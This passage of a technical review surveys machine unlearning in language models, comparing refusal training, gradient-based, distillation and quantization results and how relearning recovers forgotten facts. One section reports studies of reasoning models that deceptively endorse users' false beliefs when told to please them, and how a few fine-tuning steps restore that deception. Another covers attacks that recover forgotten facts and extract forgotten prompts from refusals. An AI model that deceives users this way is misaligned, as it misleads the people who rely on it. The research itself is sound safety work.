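In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, to make it refuse questions about fictitious people. When required to choose from four options, the model still picked the right one 46 per cent of the time. Their own method combines refusal training with a loss like NPO's on the words that state the fact, and it reduced forced-choice accuracy to 16 per cent. Without that loss, accuracy was 50 per cent.

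They take this as evidence that refusal training hides knowledge and the loss on the answer removes it. But their results don't separate the two effects that clearly, because neither part did much alone. Accuracy was 58 per cent when they kept the loss on the answer and dropped the refusal training. An accuracy of 16 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they checked whether someone could exploit the model's avoidance of the right option. The best simple rule they found was right 30 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

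### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that finds nothing may have been too weak. The logit lens missed "historical fiction" in the middle layers, although the answer was still present at the end of the network. On TOFU, perturbation recovered very little after rejection tuning, while IDK fine-tuning had the lowest patching score of any method. The models and forget-set sizes differed, but the contrast between these results is a good reason not to treat a single negative result as evidence of removal.

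Stronger probes can make a model appear to hold facts that it doesn't. A common one is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the hidden state. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a successful linear probe gives a lower bound on what the hidden state carries, provided one compares its accuracy with a suitable baseline. Without that comparison, one can't rule out that the classifier learned the answers from its own training examples or picked up general clues about which answers are likely. The best baseline is the same probe on a model that never saw the facts.

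Such a model rarely exists outside benchmarks like TOFU. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that no true oracle exists for what a model knows, and use invented subjects as a substitute. They compared the hidden states for a question that names its subject with those for an anonymous version of the same question. In all ten models they tested, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter and scattered for TOFU's invented authors. They interpret the similar directions as the mark of knowledge. The contrast may partly reflect the number of subjects. Harry Potter is one topic, while their 100 TOFU questions must involve at least five authors, since each author has only 20 questions.

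Peleg and colleagues tried to recover unlearned knowledge by putting related examples in the prompt. After unlearning with loss-based methods, DPO and RMU, models whose internal states were more scattered tended to recover less. The direction of this relationship varied with the recovery method. A geometric score of how scattered the states are can therefore predict how well a model resists one attack without measuring how much the model knows.

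Activations show only what the weights do on the tested prompts, so even a perfect reading of them could miss knowledge that remains in the weights. Suppose unlearning breaks the link between a question about when the World Health Organization was founded and the later weights that produce "1948". Those weights may be unchanged but no longer receive the input they need. The activations on every tested prompt could then match those of a model retrained without that fact. Detecting the remaining knowledge may require changing the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model on other facts.

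## Tests by further training

Further training can reconnect a stored fact to the questions that used to bring it out. But if someone trains an unlearned model on the forgotten answers and the model then gives them, it may have learned the answers again rather than recovered the old knowledge.

Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by dividing the facts to be forgotten into a training set, $T$, and a test set, $V$. They fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and then test it on $V$. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, so the fine-tuning adds no information about $V$. If the model answers questions about $V$ better than chance, the information must have survived in its weights.

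### Retraining on other forgotten facts

The test works best when unlearning has hidden many facts in the same way. Suppose a model has learned to avoid the correct dates of historical events. Training it to give some of the dates again should weaken that general tendency and bring back the others too. Deeb and Roger describe the developer's task as finding the unlearning method $U$ that holds up best against the strongest recovery method $A$:

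$$\min_U\;\max_A\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of } A_T\big(U_{T\cup V}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

The subscripts show which facts each side can use. The developer unlearns all the facts, while the person trying to recover them has only $T$. Deeb and Roger tried to recover the facts by fine-tuning, with six learning rates and up to six passes over $T$, and kept the best result.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets covered facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subject areas with little in common, and WMDP questions. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered 3,260 of them down to 785. The fourth set gave invented people random birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. Each set had five splits of 157 facts, four for retraining and one for testing. Unlearning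 used plain sentences, whereas retraining and testing used multiple choice, so a method had to remove the fact itself and not just suppress it in one format.

The random-incorrect-answer method (RIA) is a random-label objective that fine-tunes the model on plain sentences stating each wrong option for a multiple-choice question. For example, one question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973. The correct answer is 1975, so the training sentences give the other three years.

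Deeb and Roger compared RIA with gradient difference and RMU. They limited the drop in retain accuracy to 5 per cent, and within that limit RIA lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts the least. Computing the loss only on the year, instead of the whole sentence, made no significant difference to RIA or gradient difference.

After retraining, accuracy on the test facts returned almost to its original level for all three methods on all three sets of pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger measured this with the recovery rate:

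$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after retraining on } T}$$

The researchers also retrained the original model because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. Every recovery rate on pretrained facts was at least 88 per cent. The measure doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. For instance, if the original model scored 70 per cent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model regained 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing, which is still most of it.

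Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, about the level of guessing, but retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates. They also tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal states to resist fine-tuning. They needed a wider search over training settings, but recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

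### The exception for invented birthdays

Retraining recovered much less on the invented birthdays. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and RIA. A rate that low may mean almost no recovery, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent on $V$ after retraining on $T$. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, such a model would have a recovery rate of about 32 per cent.

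A control experiment makes this result more convincing. Deeb and Roger built a model in which birthdays were hidden but not removed. They first froze the second half of its layers and trained it on the birthdays to 98 per cent accuracy. Then they froze the first half, which now held the facts, and ran gradient difference on the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays was 82 per cent. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83 per cent.

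The test can therefore uncover this kind of fact when the weights still hold it. Its failure after ordinary gradient difference and RIA suggests that those methods seriously damaged the stored birthdays. In RIA's case, the argument that training on false answers only adds distractions around the truth apparently holds for facts from pretraining but not for the newly learned birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on how they built it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. They found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and replacing them reversed the finding.

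They also acknowledge that the test can miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, learning to answer some questions might not help with the others. The test also takes a lot of compute and needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't easily assess a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### Facts that models learned by fine-tuning

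The birthday result is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, where models also learn the invented facts by fine-tuning. A method could remove such facts but only hide what a model learned in pretraining. The activation-patching scores of Lee and colleagues have this limitation because they all came from TOFU. Alternate preference optimization's good score there doesn't show that training on a substitute answer would remove facts learned in pretraining.

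But facts from fine-tuning don't always disappear so easily. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) used a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on BBC news articles. For unlearning, he used a loss-based objective, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true next token. He then fine-tuned the unlearned model on a general dataset of instructions and replies that was unlikely to contain the news.

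| Measure | Original model | After unlearning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about the forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Word-for-word continuation of those articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The first two rows measure word overlap with the true text. Ordinary instruction tuning reversed about three quarters of the drop on questions but hardly any of the drop on word-for-word continuation. Klochkov concludes that the knowledge was still in the weights. The recovery in MMLU suggests that scores on questions rose because instruction tuning repaired the model's general ability to answer questions, which unlearning had damaged.

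A model retrained without the articles scored 33.1 on the questions, well below 58.1. Klochkov didn't report that model's score after the same instruction tuning, which might also raise its word overlap. Even so, better answering alone seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. The result also matters in practice because people often fine-tune models on general instructions without intending to recover anything.

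### Retraining models that deflect

Few relearning tests include a model trained to deflect, and Deeb and Roger's does not. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) included one when it unlearned TOFU authors from Llama 2 and then fine-tuned the models on the forget set itself. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO and IDK fine-tuning all regained the answers quickly. Models unlearned by the paper's own method were more resistant, but less so than a retrained model.

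Because this test trains on the forgotten answers themselves, it must compare how fast the unlearned model learns them with how fast a model that never knew them does. The IDK model learned them faster, but so did the loss-based models, so this result gives no reason to think that deflection hides facts less deeply than loss-based methods do.

There is similar evidence for methods that flatten a model's predictions. *BLADE* (2026) tested its own method and PDU, the logit-flattening method of Entesari and colleagues, by fine-tuning the unlearned models for one pass over TOFU's forget set, and the unlearning weakened in both. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasure with refusal, found that relearning damaged its method much more than attacks that only change the prompt.

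*Unlearning That Lasts* provides the best evidence that deflection can be hard to reverse. Its method, JensUn, trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated to match the length of the true answer. Instead of the ordinary prediction loss, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction $P$ and the target $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

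This divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, and it produces gentler updates at the start of training. With $q$ for the probability of the target token, the total size of the gradient on the logits is

$$2(1-q) \;\text{ for the ordinary loss} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \;\text{ for JSD}$$

When the refusal token has a probability of 1 per cent, these are 1.98 and 0.05. The retain loss has no gradient at first because the model hasn't changed yet, so a large forget gradient can damage the model before the retain loss begins to counteract it. The smaller gradient allows longer training without wrecking the model.

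The researchers tested JensUn on 100 questions about five less prominent historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct already knew many of the answers from pretraining. The researchers counted a fact as remembered if the model gave it in response to any of several rewordings of the question. The original model scored 76 per cent. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on either 200 unrelated facts or the 400 questions in the retain set, which cover related events. The table shows the percentage of forgotten facts that each model gave.

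| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| KL-Div | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

KL-Div replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fixed target phrase, this is the same as the ordinary prediction loss, so KL-Div is very similar to IDK fine-tuning. Unlearning with KL-Div looked almost perfect at first, but more than half of the original model's knowledge came back when the researchers trained the unlearned model on unrelated facts. With JensUn, which trains toward the same kind of refusal, nearly all of the knowledge stayed hidden or removed.

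The researchers also ran a version of Deeb and Roger's test on JensUn. They retrained the unlearned model on the forgotten facts from two topics and questioned it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Within the Salem witch trials topic, retraining on 10 of the 20 facts recovered one of the other 10. The samples are small, and transfer between unrelated topics may be weak. But training on wholly unrelated facts restored much of what KL-Div had suppressed, so JensUn's resistance is impressive.

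It isn't clear that the choice of divergence explains the difference between JensUn and KL-Div. JensUn used a learning rate about three times that of KL-Div and gave twice as much weight to the forget loss, so it may simply have changed the weights more. A high learning rate isn't enough by itself to prevent recovery, since the model trained with gradient difference used the same rate as JensUn and still regained about two thirds of the original model's accuracy. Comparing the two refusal losses after equally large weight changes would help separate the explanations.

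JensUn also did well on a test that should expose shallow deflection. In a longer run, the model answered none of the questions even when given the first few letters or words of each true answer. The calculation with free logits predicted that deflection would leave such continuations largely intact. Evidently, the effect can spread beyond the start of a reply with shared weights and enough training.

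### Rounding the weights

Quantization involves no training, but it provides another way to change a model's weights without teaching it anything. It stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory, and developers use it routinely. With $N$ bits per weight, a simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

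*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses weights of up to 200 to illustrate how quantization can erase the changes made by unlearning. At 4 bits the rounding step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change is lost. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56, and the two values remain distinct.

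Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers choose low learning rates and add a retain loss to protect the model's other abilities. Coarse rounding, as in 4-bit quantization, may therefore give many weights the same values in the unlearned model as in the original. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. More sophisticated rounding methods gave similar results. The rounding used no information about the forgotten text, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

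The effect was clearest for word-for-word passages from the Harry Potter books. The table gives word overlap with the true continuation. The NPO model was trained with a retain loss that kept its predictions close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

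At full precision, the NPO model looked much like the retrained one, but at 4 bits it could again continue the books, which the retrained model could not do. The original model had learned these books through fine-tuning, so this is another case of fine-tuned material surviving unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found the worst failures at 4 bits, with 8-bit results closer to those at full precision.

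Zhang and colleagues' six main methods were all versions of gradient ascent or NPO, so their results provide no direct evidence about deflection. The argument about small weight changes should apply to any objective, including IDK fine-tuning, but in the only deflection result with clear figures, JensUn's accuracy on forgotten facts was zero after quantization to both 8 and 4 bits. This could be because JensUn changed the weights more than other methods did. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, whose comparison includes refusal-trained models, found that the damage from quantization depends on both the benchmark and the objective. Removal of particular texts was much less stable than removal of WMDP knowledge.

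Larger weight changes are an obvious remedy, but they are risky. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With another version of NPO, this reduced word overlap after 4-bit quantization from 66.0 to zero. With gradient ascent, it lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Copying behavior into fresh weights

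If unlearning fails because it leaves most of the old weights in place, one could instead train new weights to behave like the unlearned model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* first tested whether imitation alone would be enough. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean text, and an oracle of the same size on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero.

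The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean almost perfectly, as measured by its outputs. But when the researchers fine-tuned it and the oracle on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model but keep addition and subtraction. The matched models behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what remained in the old weights.

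A real developer doesn't have an oracle to copy, so the researchers used ordinary unlearned models as teachers for randomly initialized students. The teachers were made with gradient difference, RMU and a uniform-target method. All three relearned the unwanted skill quickly, but their students relearned it much more slowly, and some came close to a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Results depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the uniform-target teacher scored 80 per cent on the wanted problems and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted ones, compared with 62 and 6.8 per cent for the RMU teacher, whose student was also less resistant to relearning.

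A student with random weights can learn a fact only from the teacher's outputs or the text used for distillation, so it can't pick up knowledge that sits unused in the teacher's weights. This suggests a possible weakness of deflecting teachers, which the researchers didn't test. In the calculation about the capital of France, the deflected model ranked Paris below the refusal but still above Rome and Oslo. A student that copied all of those probabilities could also learn that ranking, which a fully uniform target would not contain.

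Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They call this method UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The setting $\alpha$ determines how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ the scale of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each old weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value before the noise is added. The damaged model then learns to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of its performance on the material to keep or completes one pass over the training data. In effect, this distillation rebuilds only the abilities that the undamaged model displays.

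The researchers scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model alone and 1 is a model retrained on filtered data. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more robustness but required more repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less, so most of the benefit seems to come from weakening the old weights. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

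The advantage was smaller on a more realistic task. The researchers applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B to remove WMDP knowledge. It consistently slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation to repair the model. They used an amount of text equal to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's pretraining data, compared with 20 to 35 per cent in the smaller experiments. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more distillation would close the gap for a model of this size.

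### Undoing a change in behavior

Another approach is to anticipate the attack during unlearning. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried this on a behavior instead of a fact, using two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. When the system prompt told them to please the user, both models often endorsed the user's false belief, although they gave the right answer when asked neutrally.

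Their basic method trains the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. This resembles a substitute-answer objective, except that the substitute is true. They then tried to bring the deception back with ten fine-tuning steps on examples either taken from the unlearning data or built from new questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model endorsed the false claim.

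| Model | Original | After unlearning | After ten old examples | After ten new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1 | 1.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 63.1 | 4.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

Ten examples of deception might be enough to teach it to any model, so Tang and Khanna also trained the original models on the same examples. The original models then gave in on only 44 and 31 per cent of the questions on which they had previously resisted the user. The unlearned models therefore learned the behavior more readily than the originals extended it to new cases, which suggests that unlearning had left much of it in place. By contrast, training the unlearned models for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions left deception at 2.2 and 5.8 per cent. Ordinary further training had restored much of the news knowledge in Klochkov's experiment, but here it left the effect of unlearning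 almost unchanged.

The attack-aware version simulates 16 steps of a relearning attack during each unlearning step. It then calculates the loss on the honest answers at the attacked weights and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original weights. This favours weights from which an attacker can't easily restore the deception, but it takes about ten times as much computation per step. After further training on ten old examples, deception reached only 4.0 per cent in QwQ and 10.7 per cent in the DeepSeek model. After training on ten new ones, it was 3.7 and 9.7 per cent.

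The protection didn't extend far beyond the attack the training had simulated. It failed in QwQ after 25 examples, and an attack with three times the simulated learning rate restored deception to 72.9 per cent in QwQ and 49.5 per cent in the DeepSeek model. The training also made the models less likely to follow their instructions. The basic method had already reduced QwQ's compliance with harmless system-prompt instructions from 94.2 to 74.8 per cent, and the attack-aware version lowered it further to 70.6 per cent.

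## What the model says in place of the forgotten answer

Even if training removes a fact completely, the model still generates a reply when a user asks about it. IDK fine-tuning trains the model to refuse, and a substitute-answer objective trains it to give a false answer. Gradient ascent doesn't train it toward any particular reply.

The retrained model's replies may not be worth copying, even though it is the obvious reference point. Yuan and colleagues found that TOFU's retrained model invents answers to 74 per cent of the forget-set questions. An unlearned model that matched it perfectly would invent answers too. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents did for a living, one retrained model replied that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. In TOFU, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed.

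TOFU probably encourages this behaviour. With 20 authors to forget, the retrained model learns from 3,600 question-and-answer pairs about the other 180, which mostly train it to answer questions about authors, and rarely to decline them. The 74 per cent figure is therefore more representative of this benchmark than of retraining in general.

### Imitation or honesty

Under retraining equivalence, these inventions are correct behavior, because a model that never saw the data would produce them too. Gu and colleagues think an unlearned model should be honest instead, meaning that it recognizes what it doesn't know and says so consistently. They count a reply about forgotten material as dishonest in any of these cases:

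- The model confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact.
- It fabricates something in the fact's place.
- It expresses uncertainty, then abandons it when the user rephrases or gently repeats the question.

By this standard, TOFU's retrained model is dishonest about most of the forget set, even though it never learned those answers. Gu and colleagues also reject training on substitute answers, because a plausible falsehood misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty does.

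Chen and colleagues call their version of this goal "honest ignorance". They add the condition that the model must no longer rank the true answer first among the possible answers, but must not rank it last either, because that would reveal it.

Yuan and colleagues make a legal argument for having the model admit ignorance. If someone asks a company to delete their data and the model then gives a wrong answer about them, they can't tell whether unlearning caused the error or the model hallucinated, as language models often do. Answering "I don't know" avoids this doubt, but it is true only if the knowledge is gone. "I can't discuss that" would be true either way, but it reveals that the subject is restricted.

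The two views conflict because chat models tend to guess. Before any unlearning, Gu and colleagues' Zephyr model declined only 1.9 per cent of biosecurity questions, although it gets about a third of them wrong in multiple-choice form. If the original model answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar subject, a retrained model would do the same for the forgotten ones, and the two views would agree.

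### The cost of teaching falsehoods

Substitute answers also affect what the model says about other subjects. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* compared seven methods on RWKU's questions about famous people, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers measured collateral damage with a ratio:

$$\text{retain cost} = \frac{\text{drop in accuracy on the retain set}}{\text{drop in accuracy on the forget set}}$$

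A cost of 0.5 means the model loses one percentage point on knowledge it should keep for every two it loses on the forget set. The researchers also ran HaluEval, a general hallucination benchmark, and reported the percentage of cases without a hallucination.

| Method | Replacement | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 70.8 | 81.9 |
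| Gradient ascent | None | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | None | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Refusal | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| DPO with refusals | Refusal | 0.54 | 0.58 | 91.8 | 71.5 |
| Alternate preference optimization | False answer | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| DPO towards invented facts | False answer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on invented passages | False answer | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2 | 70.6 |

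The three methods that teach false answers reduced performance on the retain set the most for both models. Fine-tuning on invented passages reduced performance more on the retain set than on the forget set.

But the ratio doesn't compare methods at the same level of forgetting. Alternate preference optimization cut Llama's accuracy on the forget set from 92 to 28 per cent, whereas gradient ascent cut it only to 47 per cent. If damage grows faster as forgetting gets deeper, some of the first method's extra damage per point forgotten is due to that depth. That explanation doesn't apply to fine-tuning on invented passages, which left accuracy at 62 per cent.

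The researchers think contradictions among the false facts cause much of the damage. Many developers generate each false answer separately, so one passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Contradictions can also be indirect, as when a new father and grandfather are invented independently and the resulting family tree is impossible.

The researchers looked for such conflicts by comparing the gradients from pairs of training passages. A negative similarity between two gradients means that the passages push the weights in opposing directions. The similarity was negative in fewer than 10 per cent of pairs of true passages but in nearly half the pairs of invented ones.

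They then wrote one consistent false biography per person, had a language model turn it into 500 passages, and replaced any passage that departed from the biography. The conflicts between gradients almost disappeared. Accuracy on the forget set after training fell to 37.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for the contradictory passages, and accuracy on the retain set hardly changed. When only 90 per cent of the passages came from the consistent set, accuracy on the forget set was 50.9 per cent, and the researchers conclude that even a few contradictions undo the improvement.

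The effect looks more gradual on the paper's own measure, because the 90 per cent mixture did less harm to the retain set than the contradictory passages. Calculated with the original model's scores from the main comparison, the retain cost is 0.80 for the contradictory passages, 0.69 for the mixture and 0.65 for the fully consistent set. Even the lowest figure is more than twice that of gradient ascent. The contradictory passages scored 1.30 in the main comparison, much worse than the 0.80 here, so other details of the training seem to matter more than consistency.

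Training a model on falsehoods about a few people also seems to make it less truthful elsewhere, judging by its HaluEval scores. On Llama, all three false-answer methods lowered the score by at least 25 points, while gradient ascent and NPO lowered it by about 5. However, HaluEval is a poor way to compare false answers with refusals. Refusal training raised Llama's score well above the original, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal that suits HaluEval's scoring. On Mistral, DPO with refusals lowered the score by 10 points.

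They argue that a habit of fabrication is harder to repair than over-refusal, which developers can reduce by training on questions the model should still answer. That is plausible, but they didn't try to repair either one. Consistent biographies wouldn't solve the honesty problem, since users would still get false answers.

### Refusals that reveal their subject

Refusing avoids fabrication, but it can expose what the developer wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. Even if the assistant never confirms the treatment, an unusual refusal when a question mentions both the patient and HIV treatment could disclose the link. A legal assistant could disclose a confidential acquisition in the same way.

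They tested DPO with refusals, NPO and LUNAR on three models and three benchmarks: TOFU, PISTOL and DUSK (whose forget and retain sets share some knowledge). They saw only the models' written replies, not the forget set. When a model had one target to forget, they identified it in every run. They also reconstructed 86 to 95 per cent of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the benchmark. A reconstruction counted as correct if a judge model classed it as covering the same topic as a real forgotten question, even if the wording differed.

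The table gives averages across the benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Forgotten questions recovered | Reconstructed questions that were correct | Word overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with refusals | 96.6 | 58.6 | 22.7 |
| NPO | 94.3 | 53.0 | 4.1 |
| LUNAR | 78.0 | 79.9 | 12.4 |

NPO hid the answers best but exposed almost as many questions as DPO. On PISTOL, the NPO-trained model's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but Au and colleagues still recovered 96 per cent of the questions. LUNAR exposed fewer questions, but a larger share of the reconstructions were correct. Au and colleagues attribute this larger share to LUNAR's narrower refusals, whereas DPO and NPO also make the model refuse some neighboring questions.

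The NPO result is surprising because NPO's loss contains no refusal text. But Au and colleagues group NPO with refusal methods, and their NPO models evidently gave replies that looked like refusals. An NPO model that invents answers, like the one in Shen and colleagues' example that gave a false contract date, might be harder to expose this way. The comparison therefore doesn't show that every loss-based method has the same weakness as deflection.

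Real targets may also be harder to find than those in Au and colleagues' tests, where the researchers knew the prompts in the retain set and the targets also appeared there. When a model had two targets, the researchers ranked both above everything else but sometimes misjudged the number of targets.

A model can hide an answer by not giving it, but to hide which subject it was trained to forget, it must respond to questions about that subject as it does to other questions it can't answer. Refusing more questions doesn't achieve this, because it makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable boundary around the forgotten subject. Au and colleagues propose the goal of "behavioural indistinguishability", where an outsider can't tell from the replies whether a question belongs to the forget set.

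A retrained model answers questions about a forgotten author as it would about any author it had never encountered, so its fabrications don't reveal who was forgotten. People who prefer "I don't know" because it is honest tend to overlook this advantage. That answer would offer the same protection only if the model also gave it when asked about other unfamiliar people.

### Adding refusals after RMU

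A developer can also remove the knowledge first and then train the model's reply. Gu and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr, then ran two passes of IDK fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss. The refusal rate on biosecurity questions rose from 1.4 to 63.4 per cent. But when they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, it kept refusing in only about 41 per cent of those cases. It refused both times on 26.2 per cent of all the questions.

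Gu and colleagues think IDK fine-tuning teaches a superficial link between certain wordings and the phrase "I don't know". Their alternative, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), trains the internal state that precedes a refusal. They took 20 prompts that the RMU model refused and extracted a typical refusal direction $r$ from its activations. Training then moves the activations on forget-set text towards it:

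$$L_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\big\|a_\theta(x,t) - c\,r\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $a_\theta(x,t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a chosen layer, $|x|$ is the number of tokens and $c$ sets the size of the target. If $r$ were a random vector, this would be RMU's forget loss.

LUNAR also moves activations towards a refusal, but it adds the same shift to each prompt's original activations, which preserves the differences between prompts. ReVa instead gives every token of every forget-set text the same target. If its loss reached zero, later layers would receive the same vector at every position of every such text, so they could produce a refusal but not the answer to a particular question. Earlier layers could still compute that answer.

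The table shows the results as percentages. BLUR is a variant of RMU. The last column comes from a multiple-choice test with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| RMU, then IDK fine-tuning | 63.4 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 7.2 |
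| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 9.2 |

ReVa's refusals were much more stable, with about 75 per cent remaining after RMU and 98 per cent after BLUR. ReVa also took only about 6 minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK fine-tuning. However, the refusals didn't carry over to multiple choice, where the ReVa models rarely chose "I don't know".

Some of the stability may come from a general tendency to answer yes, because the follow-up was a yes-or-no question and "yes" counted as maintaining the refusal. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues asked each model whether its own answers to common-sense questions were reasonable. The rate of "yes" answers was highest for BLUR with ReVa, at 95 per cent, and lowest for RMU with IDK fine-tuning, at 83 per cent. Rewording the follow-up so that "no" confirms the refusal would help to distinguish this tendency from stable refusal.

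Gu and colleagues tested removal only through multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, and they acknowledge that they didn't study relearning in depth. They also cite ReVa's refusal rate as evidence of "strong forgetting capability", but a refusal rate can't show forgetting. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, fine-tuning on other facts the model was meant to forget brought back most of what RMU had hidden. ReVa's loss doesn't specifically target knowledge that RMU leaves in the weights, so ReVa's results are evidence of steadier refusals, not better removal.

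### Imitating a model with blurred attention

Zare Zade and colleagues combined refusal training with attention smoothing. In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. From the hidden states, the model computes three matrices, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and combines them as

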